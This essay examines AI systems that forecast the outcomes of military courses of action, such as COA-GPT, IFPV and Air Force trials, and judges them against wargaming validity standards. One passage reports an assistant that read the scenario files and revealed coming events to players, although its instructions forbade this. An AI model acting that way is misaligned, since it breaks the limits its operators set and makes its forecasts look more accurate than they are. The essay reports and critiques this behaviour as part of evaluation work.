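# Testing AI predictions of military courses of action against the validity standards of wargaming

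## Courses of action and wargames

A course of action (COA) is one candidate plan for reaching a military objective. Before a commander commits troops, the staff normally draws up several, works out what each would lead to, and recommends one. For about two hundred years, officers have done much of this analysis by wargaming, in which some play their own side, others play the enemy, and an umpire decides the outcome. Military staffs are now beginning to give the same job to artificial intelligence. A COA predictor is an AI system that takes one or more plans and forecasts their consequences as a score, a probability, a count of losses or a narrative. Wargamers have long argued about when a decision maker can learn something true from a simulated conflict, and their arguments are a good place to start in judging such a system.

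### From several plans to one

The U.S. Army plans in a fixed sequence called the military decision-making process. The staff studies the mission, develops courses of action, analyses each one, compares them, and recommends one to the commander. *FM 6-0* (2015), an Army manual for staff officers, sets out this order. The Army's *Planning and Orders Production* (2022) has since replaced its planning chapters, but Army trainers still use the same steps.

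Development is the inventive step, in which the staff works out which unit goes where, in what order, and with whose support. In analysis, the staff predicts what would happen under each option. Comparison is more routine. Every section of the staff, from intelligence to supply, ranks the options against common criteria, often in a table with a column for each option, and names the one it could best support.

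Soldiers also call the analysis step wargaming, and it proceeds in turns. In the Marine Corps Association's *Marine Corps Planning Web*, a turn begins with an action, in which Blue, the planners' own side, describes what its units do and what result it wants. In the reaction, Red, the adversary, describes its reply, and the group describes the probable outcome of the contact. Officers speaking for civilians may add another reaction. In the counteraction, Blue names the extra steps and resources it now needs, and changes the plan if necessary. Someone records all of this on a worksheet. Marine Corps University's *5-30 COA WG Tips* advises planners to analyse each option separately before comparing them, and to note advantages, disadvantages and risks along the way. Presumably this keeps a preference for one option from biasing the record of the others.

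All this takes time that staffs often lack. Harrell (2026), in *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, estimates that an Army division's planning cell, with all nine posts properly filled, needs about two days to complete every step. Harrell reports that Army observers saw divisions combine development and analysis in one meeting, which fails because an option must be finished before it can be analysed. Some plans went straight from a concept to the choice of targets without any analysis. The options are not always real alternatives either. Brender (2025), in *Risk-Decision Methodology*, draws on experience of teaching the process to describe staffs that habitually produce one directed plan "with two throwaways". An AI predictor would therefore often take the place of a hurried wargame, or be used where there would have been no wargame at all. Its speed is attractive under these conditions, but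 the weak comparison can also make it look better than it is.

### What counts as a wargame

NATO's wargaming handbook defines wargames as representations of conflict or competition in which people make decisions and respond to the consequences, in a setting where failure is safe. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) also centres its definition on the players' decisions, which shape events and are shaped by them.

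A computer model can simulate the same battle thousands of times, with software choosing the moves for both sides. NATO calls this simulation-assisted analysis, and counts it as a wargame only when human players make the decisions that drive the model. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that a simulation may calculate results within a wargame, but does not treat the simulation alone as a wargame. Mainardi (2022), in *Towards Better Civilian Strategic Education*, likens professional "wargaming" by simulation to operations research under a veneer. On any of these views, a COA predictor running alone is not playing a wargame. The case for wargames rests heavily on human opponents thinking of things that planners do not, so it applies to a predictor only if someone shows that the predictor does the same.

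The line between a wargame and a field exercise is less firm. Peter Perla, an American authority on wargaming, excluded the activities of actual forces from his 1990 definition, which the Naval Postgraduate School reproduces, so troops driving real vehicles across a training area are not in a wargame. NATO distinguishes the two by purpose, since an exercise generally tests how well people follow their training and orders, whereas wargame players are free to try something else. The UK Ministry of Defence uses a broader definition than either, and counts the US Navy's fleet manoeuvres between the world wars as "live wargames". Sepinsky (2021), in *Is It a Wargame?*, thinks the label doesn't matter as long as the people who asked for the event come away better equipped. But Sepinsky, who designs games at the American research organisation CNA, thinks it does matter when officials mistake a game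 meant to prompt discussion for one based on verified combat data.

NATO and the UK Ministry of Defence both hold that wargames are not predictive. A game can show that something is plausible, but the ministry warns that a single run can teach a false lesson, because other players, or the same players with different dice rolls, would have produced a different result. Planners have sometimes used wargames to predict anyway. On 2 August 1990, the day Iraq invaded Kuwait, the US Joint Staff asked Mark Herman, designer of the commercial board game Gulf Strike, for a game of the crisis, and he had one running that afternoon. When planners played it with real information on the forces, the war lasted two turns, with almost no American losses. This result put Herman at odds with the Army's own analysts. The game was right, but people retell the story for that reason, and one correct prediction doesn't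 show how often such games are wrong.

A course of action (COA) predictor can run the same case repeatedly and return numbers, which its users take as what will probably happen. Wargamers decline to make that claim about their own results.

### Who takes part, and to what end

A wargame starts with a sponsor, usually a senior officer or official, who brings the problem and will use the findings. The scenario is the background story, including the map, forces and politics. Players make the decisions for Blue and Red, and larger games add groups for civilians, armed factions or aid organisations. The game's director may restrict Red's players to suit the objectives or let them act freely. The adjudicator, which may be a person, a panel, a rulebook or a computer model, determines what each move achieves. Armies have argued since the nineteenth century over how strictly umpires should be bound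 by fixed rules.

Wargames with the same components can serve different purposes. A teaching game gives players experience. Mainardi recommends the board game Diplomacy to students of international relations because players must bargain and deceive, and can't blame dice for the results. They can learn from this whether or not the map of Europe is accurate. A game for exploring a problem belongs early in a study and mostly produces questions, such as those about a factor nobody had listed or a gap in a concept. A game for analysis tests a stated plan or hypothesis and needs more support and preparation. NATO advises having at least one or two analysts for every team of players and a data collection plan that the designers write beforehand. Course-of-action wargaming is analytical in this sense, and the UK Ministry of Defence thinks it is probably the most common form of wargaming in British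 defence.

In a 1966 US Naval War College manual, Francis McHugh advised designers to aim a game at one main goal, either giving commanders practice in making decisions or giving them information to use in making them. An AI predictor can supply only the information, so officers who would have learned about the enemy by playing Red lose that experience.

### One turn at a river

In an invented example, a Blue brigade must have two battalions across a river by 04:00. The North crossing has a damaged road bridge that engineers can repair in three hours, but Red watches it and keeps a tank company nearby. The South crossing has no bridge, so engineers must float one, which takes four hours, but the nearest Red tanks are an hour's drive away. The Field Grade Leader's *Part 6*, an article on brigade training, has a similar scenario, with a damaged bridge that can carry only lighter wheeled vehicles,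 a company equipped with floating bridges, and enemy scouts watching several of the few places left to cross.

The staff plays South first, in one turn covering the eight hours from 20:00. Blue sends infantry across in boats to hold the far bank while the engineers start on the floating bridge. Blue expects the bridge to open at midnight and both battalions to be across by 04:00. The Red player leaves the tanks where they are, finds the bridge with a drone and shells it. The adjudicator consults a table for artillery fire against bridging equipment, rolls a die, and rules that the shells sink two sections. The bridge opens at 02:00, and by 04:00 only one battalion is across. In the counteraction, Blue adds jammers against the drone, moves spare bridge sections forward, and asks the division for guns to silence Red's artillery. The recorder enters the delay, the new demands, and the previously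 overlooked assumption that Red has shells to spare.

Then the staff plays the same eight hours at North, starting afresh. The repair goes well and both battalions cross in time, but the Red tanks destroy twelve Blue vehicles on the far bank. The comparison looks like this:

| Criterion | North crossing | South crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Battalions across by 04:00 | Two | One |
| Blue vehicles lost | Twelve | None |
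| Extra support needed | None | Jammers, spare bridge sections, more guns |

Neither plan is better on every measure, so the commander has to decide how many vehicle losses to accept for greater speed. The entries are also uncertain, since the right-hand column would have been different if the Red player had sent the tanks south or the die had fallen differently. Suppose a COA predictor, given the same two plans, returns a 70 per cent chance that South gets both battalions across in time. South failed in the staff's single turn, but an event with a 70 per cent chance fails to happen three times in ten. That one result therefore neither refutes nor supports the predictor, and the worksheet cannot show whether 70 per cent is right.

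### Why a language model's answers vary

Many recent predictors are built around a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model consists of a very large set of numbers, which its developers adjust using a vast quantity of text until the model is good at predicting the next word or word fragment. They then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every fragment that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

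A model can answer the same question differently each time because most systems draw the next fragment of text at random, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns. Suppose a model describing the South crossing has written "The bridge opens", and gives "late" a probability of 50 per cent and "on" (as in "on time") 30. If the draw is "late", the rest of the account has to fit a late bridge, so the second battalion waits and Red gains two hours. If the draw is "on", the model describes a different battle. Operators can turn the randomness down, but tiny differences in how the hardware rounds its sums may still change a close choice, and a small change in the wording of the question can shift the probabilities themselves. An umpire's die roll is also random, but its odds come from a table that the staff can read and dispute. Nobody can check a model's odds line by line, since they come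 from its training and from whatever documents the staff has given it.

In *Accelerating Decision-Making*, published in Small Wars Journal in February 2026, an instructor and two student officers describe a trial at the U.S. Army's Command and General Staff College. They loaded a language model with Army manuals, the operation order and handbooks on both sides' capabilities, then had it adjudicate a wargame of two courses of action. In one turn, a Blue battalion of three companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies. The model's ruling left Blue with 75 per cent of its combat power and the enemy with 40. The staff thought this too optimistic. When they asked for the reasoning, the model's explanation relied on the aircraft and artillery supporting Blue, whose effect the officers had tacitly discounted. They reran the turn, and Blue's figure fell to 70 per cent with marginal air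 support, 65 with marginal artillery, and 55 when both were marginal.

The officers concluded that the model's original logic was sound. They had also discovered an assumption of their own, which is a useful result from any wargame. But the reruns show only that the figures move in a sensible direction when support weakens. There was no later battle to check the 75 against, and with only one figure reported for each condition, the gap between 65 and 70 may be due to chance. Wording also affected the results. Describing every Blue action in detail consistently favoured Blue, and the officers came to prefer a shorter description because its results seemed more realistic to them. It remains unclear whether results that seem realistic to officers are also true.

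A staff wargame of the two river crossings would take a roomful of officers hours. An AI predictor can assess both in minutes and work through a hundred variants while the officers are still on their first turn. The remaining question is what evidence would justify believing its answers.

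## How AI systems predict the consequences of a military option

A forecast that the South crossing has a 70 per cent chance of success depends on a series of smaller predictions. The system must first estimate where Red's tanks are, choose which plans to consider, and predict what Red will do when it sees the boats and how badly a given number of shells will damage a floating bridge. A mistake in any of these steps affects the final figure, and nobody can tell from the figure alone where the mistake occurred.

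### From the order to the forecast

Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, describe such a chain, from receiving a higher headquarters' order to recommending a plan. Two of the three work for South Korea's defence ministry and its research agency. The three ran no experiment and leave validation to future work, so the paper shows only what designers intend. But the design closely follows the staff's steps, so it is easy to see what each piece of software would have to predict.

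A language model extracts the tasks and constraints from the order, while other programs analyse terrain, weather and sensor reports. The system uses the results to draw a map of the enemy, and part of that map is guesswork because scouts never find every unit. Park and colleagues fill the gaps from enemy doctrine, the official principles by which an army fights. If doctrine puts artillery on the far side of high ground, the software finds suitable hills and draws the missing guns there in dashed lines. The system therefore makes its first prediction before anyone has proposed a plan, and it assumes that the enemy follows its doctrine. Red guns in an unorthodox position near the South crossing would be missing from the map and from every later calculation.

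The system described in *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), built at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, received a list with the type and exact position of every hostile unit. That is reasonable in a first experiment, but it leaves open how the system would plan against an enemy that scouts had only partly located.

Next the system generates options. This step also involves prediction, because the system has to choose which options to drop. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework from Zhengzhou University in China that writes plans for air attacks and then tests them. One software agent, the Pathfinder, proposes several routes. An Analyst estimates each route's chance of success, likely losses and duration. A Planner then turns the promising routes into timed orders for bombers and fighters, and a rule checker returns any order that breaks a limit, such as the number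 of missiles aboard. The Analyst's estimates influence the choice of plan before the main simulation runs, so a good route that the Analyst underrates may never be tested.

The third step is to predict the enemy's response. Park and colleagues would have the system write several enemy plans, estimate how likely and how dangerous each is, and play Blue's options against the most likely one. A Blue plan could therefore score well even if it would fail against Red's second most likely plan. They also suggest that one AI model could write the plans for both sides, provided its training covered enemy doctrine. That saves work, but Blue's and Red's plans will share any blind spots the model has.

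Then a rule turns moves into results. In a simulator the rule is a formula that anyone with access can read. Huang and colleagues calculate the chance that a weapon hits as

hit probability = p × (a + b × (1 − d/R)), with a + b = 1

where p is the weapon's basic accuracy, d the distance to the target and R the maximum range. Suppose p is 80 per cent and a and b are both one half. The weapon then hits 60 per cent of the time at half its range, 40 per cent at the very edge, and never beyond it. The simulator applies this rule with perfect consistency whether or not real missiles behave that way, and only a comparison with combat or firing records could settle the matter.

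Park and colleagues want to replace such formulas with a trained model, because they think fixed rules cannot cover all the variables of a modern battlefield. They propose to train it on plans that people select as the best, using tactical discussion, doctrine and historical combat data. This could be circular. If the training examples are mostly plans that experts approved, a high "probability of success" may mean little more than that a plan resembles them.

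Huang and colleagues run each plan many times and finally combine the results into one score, which rises with the success rate and falls with losses, ammunition used and departures from the planned flight paths. The weights express how many aircraft a commander would give up for a better chance at the target. Because the weights are preferences, no later event could prove them right or wrong. A staff that sees only the final ranking cannot separate these preferences from the predictions used to calculate the score.

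Both working systems also assume that Blue carries out its plan without changing it. In COA-GPT, each unit gets one command at the start and keeps to it. In IFPV, Red reacts, but Blue is not allowed to adjust its plan in response. Neither simulation therefore includes a counteraction by Blue, and both may underrate plans that leave a commander room to adapt.

### Three designs

The simplest design uses only text. A language model reads the plan and the manuals, describes the enemy's reaction, determines the losses and explains the result, as in the U.S. Army staff college's trial of two courses of action. Officers can set this up in days and use it for almost any question, including those for which no simulator has a formula. But the same model produces the enemy's move, the result and the explanation, so an error about artillery can affect all three without making the account inconsistent.

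COA-GPT and IFPV use a second design, in which language models write the plan and a separate combat simulator calculates what happens. In the simulator, a tank cannot cross a river where there is no bridge, even if the plan calls for it. The forecast can be no more accurate than the simulator, and each kind of operation needs its own simulator.

The third design, a learning agent, starts without any doctrine. It plays a simulated battle repeatedly, receives points for good results, and gradually adjusts its choices to earn more, a method called reinforcement learning. The best learning agent that Goecks and Waytowich compared with their system needed 112,000 simulated battles. Such an agent issues orders throughout the fight instead of producing a written plan that a staff could compare with others. Huang and colleagues warn that what these agents learn often transfers poorly when weapons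 or deployments change. A language model can accept a new map without retraining, although Goecks and Waytowich tested theirs on only one.

### COA-GPT against a scripted enemy

The Operation TigerClaw scenario places 16 American units west of a river with four bridges and 17 enemy units to the east. It runs in a modified version of StarCraft II, a commercial science-fiction strategy game whose Siege Tanks stand in for Abrams tanks. The enemy follows a script in which ground units drive to fixed positions at the main crossings and fire at whatever comes within range, while aircraft fly a set patrol. The American side earns ten points for each of its units that advances over a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and loses ten for each of its units that is lost or retreats.

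Goecks and Waytowich had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, now a very old model, write five plans for each version of the system, and ran every plan ten times. Without human advice, the text-only version outscored all the learning agents on average, and a version that also received a picture of the battlefield did about as well as the agents. Scores rose when the researchers gave two fixed pieces of advice, first to send both aviation units against the enemy's aircraft, then to split most of the ground force and attack the enemy's artillery. The best version scored 3.4 per cent below a human expert, who played 15 games with a mouse and keyboard and could change orders at any time.

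Fifty runs per version is less evidence than it seems. Goecks and Waytowich point out that the game is mostly deterministic, so nearly all the variation comes from differences between plans, and there were only five plans. A good part of the tactics also came from the advice. COA-GPT lost more of its own units than the learning agents or the human did, which a commander might not accept for a similar score. The researchers think the higher losses may be due to its single opening command.

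The experiment shows that a language model could write plans that did well in this game. It did not test the model's forecasting, because the model never stated in advance what score a plan would get. The model's instructions required it to explain in writing why each plan was feasible and why its benefits outweighed its drawbacks, but the researchers did not compare those explanations with the results. The prediction of each plan's outcome came from StarCraft, and the researchers did not compare the game's losses with those in an exercise or a battle.

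Soldiers later used COA-GPT at Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large experiment at Fort Irwin in California, in July 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). They can now direct it by drawing on a shared map. The Army says it aims to cut planning time from days or hours to seconds, and that soldiers' feedback shapes the software. Its account includes no figures on whether the plans worked or the forecasts were accurate.

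### IFPV and an enemy that reacts

Goecks and Waytowich named a more dynamic enemy as future work, and IFPV includes one. In its simulator, bombers try to destroy a command centre while fighters suppress the surrounding air defences. The map is flat, and each battle lasts at most 20 seconds of simulated time. Huang and colleagues further trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on recorded simulator battles to predict where the aircraft would go next. Red, the defending side, uses these predictions to aim its defences. On battles held back for testing, the model's average position error was 0.18, compared with 0.95 for the best general-purpose model.

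This tests forecasting, since the researchers compared each prediction with what the aircraft did next. But the aircraft flew in the same simulator that produced the training data, so the result shows that the model learned how the simulator behaves, and real pilots may fly differently.

Against this trained enemy, IFPV's plans succeeded in 61 per cent of runs. Plans that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote on its own succeeded in 49 per cent, and those from Qwen3-Max-Thinking in under 3 per cent. A closer comparison, using a simpler opponent, tested the full team of agents alongside one language model that wrote the plan in a single step. The team succeeded in 86 per cent of runs and the single model in 72 per cent, with average losses of 1.33 and 2.28 aircraft respectively. The gains reported in the paper's summary, a 19.4 per cent increase in success and a 41.7 per cent reduction in losses,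 come from these runs against the simpler opponent.

The choice of opponent greatly affected the results. Huang and colleagues tested plans from several language models against a basic opponent called No_Brain, the general-purpose language model GLM-5, and their trained enemy. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the attack succeeded.

| Plans written by | Difficulty | Against No_Brain | Against GLM-5 | Against the trained enemy |
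|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Easy | 59 | 100 | 48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Difficult | 55 | 73 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Easy | 53 | 53 | 44 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Difficult | 65 | 100 | 53 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | Easy | 7 | 67 | 4 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | Difficult | 4 | 33 | 1 |

A staff testing Gemini's plans on the easy setting would have forecast certain success against one Red and roughly even odds against another. The unrounded GLM-5 figures are all multiples of one fifteenth, so they may come from only 15 runs each, but a gap of 52 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The trained enemy's advantage over No_Brain is much smaller. According to the paper's summary, the trained enemy stops 31.8 per cent more attacks than a rule-based one. However, averaging the published results for four planners at both difficulty levels gives failure rates of 66 per cent against No_Brain and 71.5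 per cent against the trained enemy, and it is not clear where the 31.8 per cent comes from.

Huang and colleagues also compared the text-only design with the simulator. A language model and human experts each ranked seven plans on paper, and the simulator then ranked the plans by running them. The experts' order matched the simulator's except that they swapped the top two. The language model picked the winner but swapped the plans that came fourth and sixth. The plan it ranked fourth came sixth in the simulator because it flew into Red's predicted fire.

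The researchers conclude that plausible text is no substitute for simulation. That seems right, but the experts nearly matched the simulator without running it, and seven plans are a very small sample. In another test of seven numbered plans, Plan 7 succeeded most often against the trained enemy, at 73 per cent, yet Plan 7 comes last in the ranking, where it is reported to have failed under concentrated fire. If these are the same plans, the results are hard to reconcile.

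### Trials with officers

Staff colleges and the U.S. Air Force have had officers try AI planning tools, and their reports mostly discuss how long the work takes. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (2026) describes a game on 12 November 2025 in which 32 officers fought an Indo-Pacific campaign. They entered their moves in a spreadsheet, and a language model returned a narrative of each turn with tables of losses, supplies and positions. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) reports another trial at the college, in which two students with AI agents analysed a mission while 14 others did so by hand.

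The Air Force calls its experiments Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software teams watch officers at work, build tools over about two weeks, and then compare results with and without the tools. The second sprint, in summer 2025, covered the choice of weapon for a given target, and the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) gives the official results. The third covered fuller courses of action, such as a bomber's route with its refuelling and escorts. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the Air Force's account of the third sprint.

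| Trial | Pace with AI | Pace without AI | Verdict on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff college wargame | Nine turns in under three hours | Two turns at most | Observers found the plans comparable to an experienced headquarters' |
| Staff college mission analysis | Two students, two hours | Fourteen students, about five hours | 60 per cent "equivalence" to the human product |
| Second Air Force sprint | About eight seconds | About 16 minutes | Accuracy "on par" with humans |
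| Third Air Force sprint | Under one minute | About 19 minutes | 97 per cent viable for the best tools, 48 per cent for humans |

The time savings are large and probably real, since time is easy to measure. The last column is much harder to interpret, because each trial used a different definition of quality and none compared a forecast with a later event.

Senior observers judged the finished plans in the wargame, but by then the officers had repeatedly overruled the model. They had corrected optimistic loss estimates and made the enemy deadlier when the model underestimated its missile salvoes. The observers were therefore judging the joint work of the officers and the model, so their approval cannot be credited to the model's predictions. Small Wars Journal also counts the nine turns as equivalent to 900, because the model produced hundreds of random variations within each turn. These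 variations show how widely the model's answers vary, but if it underestimates enemy missiles, it will do so in most of the 900.

One result from that game is more persuasive. In the sixth turn, the model identified a staging-base fuel shortage that the supply planners had missed. Planners can check such a warning by adding up stocks and consumption, without waiting for a war. In the same report, the model also forecast ship losses, which planners cannot check this way.

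The 60 per cent score in the mission analysis trial measures how closely the AI's work matched the human staff's. The students defined 100 per cent as an exact match, so even an improvement on the staff's work would have lowered the score. They thought the AI's mission statement was clearer than the human version. Most of the shortfall came from missing maps and diagrams, and the score rose to 90 per cent when the slides that depended on them were excluded. The AI team also omitted risk assessments, which the students traced to gaps in their own instructions.

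The Air Force's measure, viability, is closer to a test of whether a plan would work. But Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force, whose team led the series, said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the machine's options in the second sprint "weren't necessarily completely viable". In one kind of error, the software chose a weapon with an infrared sensor although the sky was cloudy. The Department of War reported that the software was about as accurate as humans, and that one change to an algorithm would have raised the validity of its recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent.

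The third sprint's 97 per cent is also not directly comparable with the 48 per cent, because it comes from the best machine tool, while the 48 per cent describes typical human performance. Picking the best of several tools after the event overstates the machines' advantage. Henley does not say who decided which plans were viable, or by what rule. The simulation did not fully include weather, and staff introduced closed airfields and delays by hand, so the result is weak evidence that the tools had overcome their earlier trouble with clouds. One officer who took part called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions", good enough to build on.

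The sprints continued in May 2026, when the Air Force and Space Force combined several AI tools in one experiment, DefenseScoop reported. The unclassified software was designed from the start to move onto classified networks, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. On 30 November, a top Air Force official predicted that AI would transform wargames in the coming years (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*).

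Other projects also promise to save labour. GenWar, at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, uses language models to automate the creation and replay of scenarios. Small Wars Journal presents it as a way to reduce the effort that traditional exercises require. Thunderforge, which the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced in March 2025 with Scale AI as the main contractor, is meant to bring AI agents into planning at major American commands. Faster planning would help military staffs, but it would not show that the forecasts are accurate.

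In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) describe watching a team use Donovan, another Scale AI product, at a U.S. Army War College game in July 2025. The team asked Donovan for a plan and received one that looked sound but ignored resource limits. The players took about thirty minutes to notice, and even then one of them defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, but it shows that a plausible forecast can do harm before anyone has tested it, and that planning faster helps little if the staff spends the time saved on a plan it cannot supply.

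Officers may also use these tools least in the planning stages where prediction matters most. In *Human-Machine Planning*, Chapa and Cantu (2025) found that students at the Marine Corps staff college used a language model mainly in mission analysis, early in the process, and less when developing and comparing plans. The few who kept using it reported better answers, but they were self-selected and rated their own results.

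### Whether the advice helped

*Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) measured results rather than opinions. The simulation company CAE and the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory had ten people guard a simulated site and deal with intruders, attacks and false alarms. Each person played both a quiet and a busy scenario, with and without an assistant that recommended the next step. The researchers found most of its suggestions credible, though it once offered additional armed units that did not exist.

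The credible advice did not improve the outcome. In the busy scenario, participants dealt fully with about 42 per cent of the threats without the assistant and 41 per cent with it. The share they investigated at all fell from 84 per cent to 67 per cent. Eye-tracking showed that they spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant's text and correspondingly less watching the site, which may explain the drop. The ten participants were CAE employees with no military experience, and the task may have been too simple to need advice, so trained officers with a better display could well do better. Still, a panel of experts reading the assistant's suggestions would probably have approved most of them and missed the drop in performance.

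Price and colleagues also found that the assistant sometimes told players what would happen next when they asked, although its instructions forbade this. It had read the scenario's configuration files, which listed the coming events. A test of its forecasts on that scenario would have shown excellent accuracy because the assistant already had the answers.

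## What makes a wargame valid

High accuracy on a test is evidence only if the test measures what its users care about, and wargamers have long disagreed about what their own games should achieve. Some want a game to reproduce real battles, while others accept one that answers the sponsor's question and from which the players learn something.

### The knowledge a game yields

In *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, Rubel (2006), then chair of the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, counts knowledge from a game as valid if it fits the real environment well enough to help solve problems. Such knowledge is predictive in a limited sense, because a commander who understands causes and effects can do better than guess. But countless small accidents also affect a war, so Rubel concludes that no game can truly predict one. A game's findings are at best "indicative", meaning that they point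 to possibilities and likely causes, and someone still has to judge whether these hold outside the game.

How much judgement this takes depends on the problem, and Rubel borrows a scale of indeterminacy from the wargaming researcher John Hanley. Indeterminacy is statistical when the staff doesn't know which hill hides Red's guns but knows how often Red uses each hill. It is stochastic when chance affects the result even from a clear starting position, such as whether a given shell hits the bridge. It is strategic when Red can choose between shelling the bridge and sending tanks. It is structural when planners understand the problem too poorly to list the choices, for example if nobody knows how a neighbouring government would react to the crossing. Hanley thinks wargames suit this last kind of problem because they are loosely structured too. A COA predictor may return "70 per cent" in all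 four cases, and planners can't tell from the figure which kind of indeterminacy is involved.

Rubel worries most about artefacts, faults that corrupt a game's causes and effects. An umpire may read the wrong weapons table, or players may take risks they would avoid with real lives at stake. In the Naval War College's Global War Game of 2000, Blue commanders had to act quickly on the brink of war. The directors pressed the few experts playing the national leadership to decide fast and aggressively, so the commanders could strike first, and Blue won overwhelmingly. The official conclusion was that computer networks had made command faster and that this was very good. Rubel, who watched the game, thinks the leadership was too unrealistic to support that conclusion.

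In *Why Wargaming Works* (2011), Peter Perla and Ed McGrady argued that games appeal to people because players live through a story in which their own decisions matter, and that this experience can change how players think, for good or ill. If so, a game can persuade people more than a written study with the same content, and their conviction afterwards is not evidence that the game's lesson is true. People who use an AI predictor don't have this experience, but a fluent account of a battle may also persuade them more than it should.

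### Games that appear valid

In October 2017 the Military Operations Research Society, an American association of defence analysts, convened a working group on the validity of wargames. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson et al., 2017) reports the group's working definitions. Under these, a game is valid if the sponsor's objectives are suited to gaming and drive the design, the organisers run the game as designed, they report it honestly and completely, and the sponsor accepts it as valid. The group called these definitions "necessary but insufficient". None of the four conditions requires comparing the game with a real event, so an honest, well-run game with an outdated artillery table could meet them all. One member, Gil Cardona of US European Command, wrote afterwards that a game should count as valid if the sponsor leaves "feeling fed" and with the objectives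 met, a test the Global War Game of 2000 might well have passed.

The group treated utility separately. A game has utility if its participants gain something and people act on what it showed, with an observable effect on national security. Rubel describes how games between the world wars repeatedly showed that an American fleet sailing to relieve the Philippines would need island bases on the way. The US Navy took many years to give up on sailing there directly, so the finding was sound but had little utility for a long time.

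The group hypothesized that the opposite of a valid and useful game is one that "appears valid and deceives the decision maker into making poor decisions". An obviously broken game does less harm, since few people will rely on it. Downes-Martin and colleagues cite three risk factors that the physicist David Goodstein found in nearly all cases of scientific fraud. The researchers thought they already knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in a field where nobody expects to reproduce an experiment exactly. The group saw all three in wargaming. It stressed, however, that risk factors don't prove deception and that people who mislead a sponsor may sincerely believe they are right.

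A company that tests its own predictor on cases it chooses has the first two risk factors. It could remove the third by letting outsiders rerun the tests. The hypothesis also suggests that officers' approval is a poor safeguard, since a deceptive forecast looks right by definition.

### Four properties that can come apart

Face validity means that a result looks plausible to people who know the subject. If a predictor gives the South crossing a 70 per cent chance of getting both battalions across in time, and the officers find its explanation sensible, the forecast has face validity. SIMNET, a network of American tank simulators, also had face validity, because its users said it "feels right". The US Office of Technology Assessment (1995) explained in *Distributed Interactive Simulation of Combat* why that was not enough. A real tank commander looks for camouflaged vehicles at a thousand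 yards or more, using visual details too fine for SIMNET's screens to show. The search felt the same in the simulator, but crews spotted their targets at a different average distance, and only a systematic comparison could reveal this.

Face validity also leaves little for others to check. The Dupuy Institute's *Face Validation* (2019) says that its author, who has long experience of testing combat models against historical data, had never seen a report of a face validation. The paper also questions whose opinion counts, since the expert could be an outsider, a colleague or even the model's designer.

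Construct validity means that a test measures what it is meant to measure. A forecast can look right without it. In the staff college trial of two courses of action, describing every Blue action in detail consistently favoured Blue. A predictor with that fault would partly be measuring how much the planners had written. To check for it, the staff could rewrite the South plan at twice the length without changing any action. If the forecast rose from 70 to 80 per cent, the officers might find both figures plausible, but the increase would come from the added text.

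A predictor can pass this check and still forecast badly. Suppose its estimate falls when Red gets more guns, rises when Blue gets jammers, and stays the same when only the wording changes. It measures the chance of crossing in time, but its artillery data date from before drones directed the guns. Of a hundred crossings that it rates at 70 per cent, only 40 succeed. It has construct validity but lacks predictive validity, which requires forecasts to match what later happens, or what happened in cases the system had not seen. Reading its explanations would not expose the fault, so someone has to compare its forecasts with the outcomes of crossings.

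Reliability means that running the same case again gives the same answer. Suppose another predictor, run three times on South, gives 50, 70 and 90 per cent. Over many crossings its average answer matches the results, so the average has predictive validity, but a single answer isn't reliable. If the predictor always gives North 60 per cent, a staff that runs it only once on South has a one in three chance of getting the 50 per cent answer, which makes South look worse than North.

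Reliability alone proves very little, because a program with no randomness could give South 95 per cent on every run and still be wrong. It is also the easiest of the four to demonstrate, since the tester needs no facts about terrain, weapons or Red.

### Valid for which decision?

The US Department of Defense divides model approval into three tasks, which the Office of Technology Assessment set out in 1995. Verification means checking that the software matches the developer's description and specifications. Validation means determining how accurately the model represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses". Accreditation is an official decision that the model is acceptable for a specific purpose.

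For Huang and colleagues' missile-hit formula, with the values used earlier, verification would confirm that the simulator returns a 60 per cent chance of a hit at half the maximum range. Validation would establish whether real missiles hit about 60 per cent of the time at that distance. An official might then accredit the simulator for comparing air attacks, but not for deciding how many missiles to buy. A language model is difficult even to verify. The tester can verify the software around it, but cannot check its judgements against a specification, because no developer has set out the correct ruling for every possible river crossing.

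Validity makes little sense without reference to intended uses. A commander choosing between North and South mainly needs the two in the right order, while the officer who orders spare bridge sections needs to know how many Red will sink. A predictor that overestimates the chance of success by 20 points at every crossing may still serve the commander who only wants a ranking, but it would mislead one who wants to know whether to cross at all.

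Hodges (1991), in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, took this reasoning furthest. Hodges, then at the American research organisation RAND, called a model bad if data contradicted it, if it was grossly implausible in some respect, or if nobody had been able to test it. Most military combat models were bad in at least one of these senses. Hodges wanted to reserve the word "validation" for models used to predict, and to judge models used for other purposes by what each purpose requires.

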